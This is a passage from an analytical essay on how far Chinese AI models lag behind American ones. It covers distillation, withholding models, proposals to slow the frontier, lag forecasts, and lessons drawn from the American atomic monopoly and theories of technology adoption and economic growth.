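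Some of the recent progress may have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user gw offers one for a sharp improvement in how well OpenAI's models predict text. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training. In gw's account, it fixed those problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used compute it already had for larger training runs. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. If gw is right, part of the speed-up was a one-time gain that won't compound.

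Denain was also cautious in his September interview with Lambert. He did not consider the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic had published strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. METR's later assessment is better evidence because it measures results and not just use, but it covers only one year at one company.

Even a strong feedback loop would not necessarily lengthen the lag. Chinese developers also use AI in their research, and their models are about as good as the ones American developers had three to eight months earlier. If those models speed up Chinese research as much as they sped up American research, Chinese developers will go through the same acceleration a few months later, and the lag will stay the same. The gap in capability would still grow, because the same number of months would represent more progress.

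The lag itself would grow if the leader got more research than its followers out of a model of the same ability. This is likely, because the leader can run more copies of the model and test more of their ideas. Epoch AI expects this could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stayed fixed. Anthropic similarly argues that an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in methods.

In a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) warns that a fairly steady lag could turn into a lasting difference in speed if less knowledge reaches followers just as the leaders' feedback loops get stronger. Qi accepts that the evidence doesn't yet show this. Qi's starting point was the latest version of the Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. The same Kimi model had ranked near the top before Artificial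 Analysis changed its tests in late October, so its fall in the ranking can't show that the United States suddenly pulled away.

### What happens when the best models stay private

If a leader stopped selling its best models, followers couldn't distil them and would have to learn from older ones, though they could still hire the leader's researchers, steal its secrets or take encouragement from its announcements.

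Suppose a leader keeps each model private for three months and a follower can learn only from released ones. In the catch-up model's original example, the follower is 5.4 months behind the released models, so it is 8.4 months behind the private ones, and the leader's advantage is 1.42 times instead of 1.25. With the faster frontier, the same delay lengthens the lag from 4.2 to 7.2 months and raises the advantage from 2 to 3.3 times. Withholding models therefore becomes more effective as progress speeds up. Withholding them also makes the lag harder to see, because public tests would still show 5.4 or 4.2 months.

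Anthropic has already restricted some releases, giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. A leader can therefore make substantial use of a model, and share it with partners, without giving followers much to train on.

But if Anthropic withholds a model while OpenAI or Google sells one nearly as good, followers can learn from that one instead. To prevent this, all the leading developers would have to withhold comparable models, and each would lose revenue that helps pay for its chips. A company might accept the loss if its best model were worth more for doing research than as a product, which becomes more likely as AI does more of the research.

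Secrecy also makes it harder for governments to know how far ahead or behind their companies are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. A follower's government might think its companies were five months behind when they were eight, and a leader's government could easily make the same mistake.

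### If the leader slows down

Some people at the frontier now want the leader to slow down. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer and that safety work needs time to keep up. He proposes slowing the rate of improvement without halting it. Outside evaluators would first work inside each company, then companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and finally democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination could provide that time without the United States losing its lead.

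Whether that is possible depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from the leader. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, which comes from Chinese chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research tools.

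Some simple arithmetic shows why the division matters. Suppose a follower is five months behind, both sides are improving at the same pace, and the leader then halves its pace:

- If all the follower's progress is home-grown, it draws level in ten months.
- If half is borrowed, and the borrowed half slows down with the leader, the follower improves at three-quarters of its old pace and draws level in 20 months.
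- If all of it is borrowed, the follower never draws level.

All three followers start with the same lag, so we can't use today's lag to predict what a slowdown would do. The borrowed part of a follower's progress also wouldn't slow down immediately, because a follower five months behind still has five months of the leader's past work to learn from.

Chinese developers borrow a good deal, by methods AsiaOne describes as increasingly sophisticated, but their own training and research also contribute substantially. Nobody has measured well how much each contributes. tilmanr and Schaeffer would focus on distillation because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to reduce. An American slowdown would be much safer if distillation and access to foreign chips ended first.

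*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States can afford to slow down because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. It would keep its chips during a slowdown, and as AI improves, chips can increasingly supply the work of additional researchers and workers. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including export controls breaking down and China pooling its compute when the United States can't. If three American companies shared the US compute equally, each would have only three times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's.

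*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) responds to a second essay that Amodei published on 30 November. Lifland thinks the American lead over China is far too short for what Amodei wants. Making the risk very small would, in Lifland's view, take many years of slowdown, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible to buy time for negotiations, and resume it slowly if they failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

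A more specific proposal shows how quickly a slowdown could use up the lead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, let auditors check, and then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. For a company that starts with that share at 64%, they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement by AI) by about a year. A follower five months behind that kept its old pace would then get there about seven months before the leader. A unilateral cap of that size would therefore be safe only if the follower also slowed down or the leader could lift the cap in time.

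### Forecasts of the lag

Anthropic forecast a 12- to 24-month American lead if Washington tightened chip controls and acted against distillation. It was arguing for both policies and, as a competitor of the Chinese developers, would gain from them. Washington has since restricted rented compute but has done much less to stop distillation.

Anthropic's forecast is harder to reconcile with its expectation of faster progress. On the rough calculation from past growth in effective compute, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of about ten months. If progress doubled in speed, the same advantage would give only five months, and a 12-month lead would require an advantage of about 225 to one. The leader would also need better methods than its rivals, which Anthropic expects AI-driven research to produce. But at double speed, even a six-month lead would represent as much progress as a 12-month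 lead did before.

Other forecasts are more modest. Epoch AI expects the lag to narrow little for two or three years and is much less certain about the longer term. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be close to the DeepSeek researchers' own estimate of the lag without distillation and only slightly longer than CAISI's spring estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

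The gap could also close. In Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, American policymakers leave the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up with American ones or even overtake them. Anthropic presents this scenario as a warning to influence policy and does not estimate its probability. Epoch AI thinks China's chances of catching up in chip production improve over time. Qi expects China to do better in fields such as video generation and robotics, where its large online platforms and factories may supply data that American companies lack.

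The lag in 2027 seems most likely to be roughly four to nine months, though it could easily be longer if leaders withheld their best models. The gap in capability is more likely to grow than the lag, because if the frontier sped up, the gap would widen even if followers stayed the same number of months behind.

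## Whether a rival months behind restrains the leader

AI followers that stay four to nine months behind restrain the leader only if it needs longer than that to turn its lead into a lasting advantage. A leader that expects rivals to draw level soon may decide that its lead isn't worth exploiting, or it may hurry to exploit it before they catch up.

The best historical test is the American monopoly on atomic bombs. For 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with them. Yet it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and it won few concessions from the Soviets. Either something other than a Soviet bomb must have restrained the United States, or four years was too short to exploit the lead.

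### A monopoly with few bombs

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the size of the arsenal:

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |

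Even these few weapons were hard to use. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the confrontation during the monopoly, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them from 1946 until mid-1948. The bombers also needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit the target.

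The Soviet Union could also hit back by invading Western Europe. In March 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten divisions to defend it, while the Soviets had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and well over 100 more at home. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun the Continent in about six months, and some thought it could do so in two. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country (Holloway, *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*). The committee expected the attacks to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but thought they might strengthen the population's will to fight (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

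The United States built only four nuclear weapons in 1947, compared with 123 in 1949. A government determined to exploit its monopoly would presumably have pushed harder, and the arsenal might have grown faster. The small numbers therefore don't prove that four years was too short to exploit the monopoly.

### The Berlin blockade

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb didn't deter the Soviet Union from challenging the United States directly. On 24 June 1948, 14 months before its own first bomb test, the Soviet Union cut the last land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin. It hoped to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state or, failing that, to drive them out of the city.

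The Soviets were careful, though. They had tried milder harassment for months to see how the West would react. They made no preparations for a wider war and hardly interfered with the airlift that supplied the city, although they could have seriously disrupted it by jamming radar. They even allowed some trade between West Berlin and the surrounding Soviet zone. When the airlift succeeded, they lifted the blockade, and the West German state went ahead. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of the American bomb, but concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin.

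President Truman was careful too. In July 1948 he sent B-29s to Europe as a signal, but Holloway notes that nobody had modified them to carry atomic bombs. That same month the armed forces asked Truman for custody of the bombs, which a civilian agency held. He refused, telling them "this isn't a military weapon", according to Wellerstein (2025).

Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that concessions would look like weakness and invite more pressure. If that is right, a large lead can make a follower avoid fighting without making it obey.

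### Why the United States didn't attack

Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. After the atomic tests at Bikini, an official evaluation board recommended in 1947 that the armed forces be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider it. In August 1950, a year after the monopoly ended, Navy secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson from his post for making a similar case to the press.

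Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* examines the case for preventive war during the American nuclear monopoly and why the United States didn't start one. According to Blackwell's review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, the book lists Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among the advocates. Russell wanted to threaten war while only one side had the bomb, to prevent a later war in which both sides had it. Quester argues that the United States held back because a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. He also doubted that victory would have solved the problem of nuclear weapons permanently.

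Truman's private remarks fit this explanation. He repeatedly told officials that he never wanted to use the bomb again, although he said in September 1948 that he would if he had to. But preventive war was a respectable enough idea for the Joint Chiefs to put it to the president. According to the review forum H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the impulse toward it was much stronger than many scholars think.

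Military weakness is the main competing explanation. It works well for 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs, but less well for 1952, when it had 841 and the Soviet arsenal was still small. By then the restraint must have come more from things like moral reluctance, the views of allies and the danger to Western Europe. It's hard to say how much each mattered, because we can't know what a more ruthless president would have done.

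American leaders also thought they had more time. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin collected their forecasts of the first Soviet bomb, which ranged from two years to never. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. People kept predicting "five years" as the years passed. Those with the most access to secrets tended to give the longest estimates, partly because Groves knew how much of the world's known uranium he had bought.

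A leader can therefore waste a lead because it expects the lead to last. It can also underestimate its lead. In 1947 the Soviets hinted that they already had the secret of the bomb, and Gordin thinks the hint was useful for deterring an attack. A follower that makes its lag look shorter may restrain a leader it can't yet match.

### From invention to use

The United States invented the bomb in 1945 but took about four more years to build an arsenal that its generals could plan a war around. An AI leader also has to put its model to work, and so does the follower. The follower's delay in actually using an ability is

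lag + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time.

Suppose the follower gets an equally good model five months late, and the leader's armed forces need 24 months to learn to use theirs well:

- If the follower's forces also need 24 months, they are five months behind in use.
- If they need 36 months, they are 17 months behind.
- If they need only 18 months, they are a month ahead, despite having the model later.

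When adoption takes years, differences in how fast each side adopts can easily outweigh a lag of a few months.

Michael Horowitz, who disagreed with Gilli and Gilli about how hard weapons are to copy, set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It holds that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich established powers gain most. If it is cheap but disruptive, newcomers can gain because they have fewer habits to break. Suicide bombing, for example, spread among newer militant groups, but the Provisional IRA never adopted it. An innovation that is both expensive and disruptive spreads to few countries, so the leader's advantage lasts longer.

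Britain's experience with aircraft carriers shows that inventing something first doesn't guarantee using it best. Britain had the first flat-deck carrier in 1918, but for most of the period between the wars its air force, not its navy, controlled the aircraft on board. By 1941 the American and Japanese navies were ahead in carrier warfare.

Horowitz's theory implies that a follower's slightly weaker model matters more in some military uses than in others. A hacking unit can start using a better model without reorganising the army around it. Using AI to direct large numbers of drones requires money for the drones and commanders willing to delegate decisions to software. A few months' lag in the model might therefore decide the outcome in hacking, but hardly matter in drone warfare if the commanders take five years to adapt.

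The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks economic power depends even less on being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through the whole economy, rather than by dominating new industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more overall because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. It had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them. Similarly, Japan took the lead in parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s, while the United States did more to spread computers through its economy.

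Jeffrey Ding's theory implies that a nearly equal model is good enough for a follower, since a five-month lag matters little when a technology takes decades to spread through an economy. But the model won't help the follower much without the engineers, firms and computing capacity to put it to use. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, so a short lag in models could make China look like a stronger rival than it is.

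The theory is based on a few slow transitions. Factories had to rebuild their shop floors to get the most out of electric motors, whereas a company can switch to a new AI model in an afternoon. AI agents may also do some of the engineering that adoption requires, which would speed up adoption on both sides and make the lag in models matter more.

### How the Chinese state uses near-frontier models

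Chinese institutions are at least trying to use the models they have. Anthropic says the Chinese military is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and supporting hacking. SCSP finds documented state use of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, and research with both, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. The government integrations it found cluster in 2025 and 2026, after DeepSeek-R1 brought China closer to the frontier.

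Both organisations want Washington to do more to protect the American lead. The purchases and integrations also don't show how well the systems work, since an army can buy a model and then use it mainly to write reports. But the evidence does suggest that Chinese agencies didn't wait for a model equal to the best American one.

Anthropic argues that whoever controls a model with a new ability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating a swarm, can field the ability in weeks rather than years. This is believable for hacking but much less so for swarms, which also need vehicles, radios that work under jamming, and trained crews.

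China's shortage of chips probably limits its economy more than its armed forces. Huawei's output this year would probably be more than enough for the army to run a million AI agents at once, but serving hundreds of millions of workers and consumers would take far more chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. On Jeffrey Ding's theory, the chip shortage may handicap China more than its lag in models.

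Yet Anthropic also accepts that China could come out ahead with slightly worse models if it adopted them faster and sold them more cheaply abroad. Beijing's AI+ policy aims to spread AI through the economy and the state. Anthropic reported in May that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier ones. But Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that open-weight models now account for most production use and are the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to switch to a cheaper model, so its rankings are weak evidence of what large companies use.

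### What a lead of months is worth

The argument that a follower can restrain the leader is that it doesn't need to match the leader, only to make an attack or an attempt at domination too damaging to be worthwhile. The Soviet Union did this with its army before it had an atomic bomb. In the autumn of 1950, when China was deciding whether to enter the Korean War, officials who favoured entering argued that their Soviet ally's bomb would deter an American nuclear attack. Less than a year earlier, the Soviets had enough plutonium for only three bombs.

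China entered the Korean War, and the United States didn't use the bomb. Holloway gives several other reasons for the American decision, including a lack of good targets in Korea and strong opposition from NATO allies, so it isn't clear how much the Soviet arsenal contributed.

China's nuclear weapons would deter an American attack even if its AI were a year behind America's. Much of the restraint on an AI leader may therefore not depend on the lag. This would change if AI helped the leader find and disable those weapons, or gain so much economically that it had no need to attack.

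The opposite case is strongest for abilities that give an advantage quickly. The owner of the first model to find a flaw in widely used software can either get the flaw fixed or keep it secret and use it to break in. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months and describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Aspen Digital thinks the usual practice of reporting flaws and fixing them weeks or months later is already too slow against attackers with AI.

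A follower's older model is only partly useful for defence, because it can't fix flaws it can't find. The follower would also find it hard to retaliate with such a model, since Kimi K3 never completed a full attack in the Chrome tests. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared China's position after Mythos Preview to sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun.

A leader that broke into important networks during those months might keep its access after the follower caught up. That would be a serious advantage, but probably not a lasting one by itself. The follower could disconnect its most important systems, replace infected machines and retaliate in other ways. A hacking lead would matter most alongside a planned military operation.

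Automated research could make a short lead grow. If the leader's AI began improving itself quickly, the leader might make what would ordinarily be years of progress in a few months, as in Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff. The leader would still have to turn better AI into wealth or weapons before its rivals could respond.

### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson considers an economic route to dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries today grow at roughly constant rates, so a country that starts out twice as large as another and grows at the same rate stays twice as large. AI that could do both mental and physical work might change this. An economy could use its output to build more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. In Davidson's simplest model, output after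 t years is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy with twice the output grows twice as fast.

For example, suppose one economy starts with an output of 2 and a growth rate of 10% a year, and another starts with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 5%. After five years, their outputs are 4 and 1.33, so the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller. After nine years, they are 20 and 1.82, a ratio of 11. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after ten years, so it can't hold for that long, but it shows how a moderate lead could become overwhelming without any fighting.

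Davidson then considers what could prevent this:

- Trade joins economies together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly lift the United States that high, and notes that the United States and its allies are already there.
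- No country makes everything it needs. Cutting off trade suddenly might reduce output threefold, though a fast-growing leader could recover quickly or separate gradually.
- Followers copy. Davidson finds this objection, the advantage of backwardness, the most convincing.

The copying would be hard to stop, because American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. A German firm, for example, might use American AI to build better robots in Germany, and they would stay there. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

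A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the online forum LessWrong argued that copying would become much harder once AI did all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and rivals would have nobody to recruit. The reader thought that a head start of years would certainly be enough for even a small country to outgrow the world, and that months might be, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

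That is a large condition, because other countries could see a rival pulling away over several years, and those with nuclear weapons would have a strong reason to threaten it before it was too late. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, calls his conclusions tentative, and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. His argument also depends more on a country's share of world output than on its lead in months. A five-month lead would matter mainly if it helped push the leader's share above half of world output.

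### When a close follower makes the leader hurry

The Soviet bomb didn't slow the United States down. Within about five months of the test, Truman announced that the country would develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the American arsenal grew from 170 weapons in 1949 to 841 in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable hydrogen bomb in 1955. According to Holloway, leaders came to a shared understanding in the mid-1950s that nuclear war was unacceptable. Imitation eventually helped produce restraint, but only after a dangerous arms race.

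A follower may be most at risk just before it catches up, when it is close enough to alarm the leader but can't yet retaliate. The Soviets kept quiet about their 1949 test, and Gordin thinks they had reason to fear that news of it would provoke an American attack before they had built a stockpile. Stalin said afterwards that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or 18 months later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on the Soviet Union.

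Anthropic expects a similar effect in AI. It argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without careful safety testing, and governments will be more reluctant to regulate them. It also thinks talks with China on AI safety would go best if the United States had a large lead. Its point about pressure is plausible and also applies to competition between American companies.

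A longer lead could give the leader time to be careful, but nothing would require it to use the time that way. It could instead spend the extra months looking for flaws in other countries' networks or extending its advantage until they could no longer catch up.
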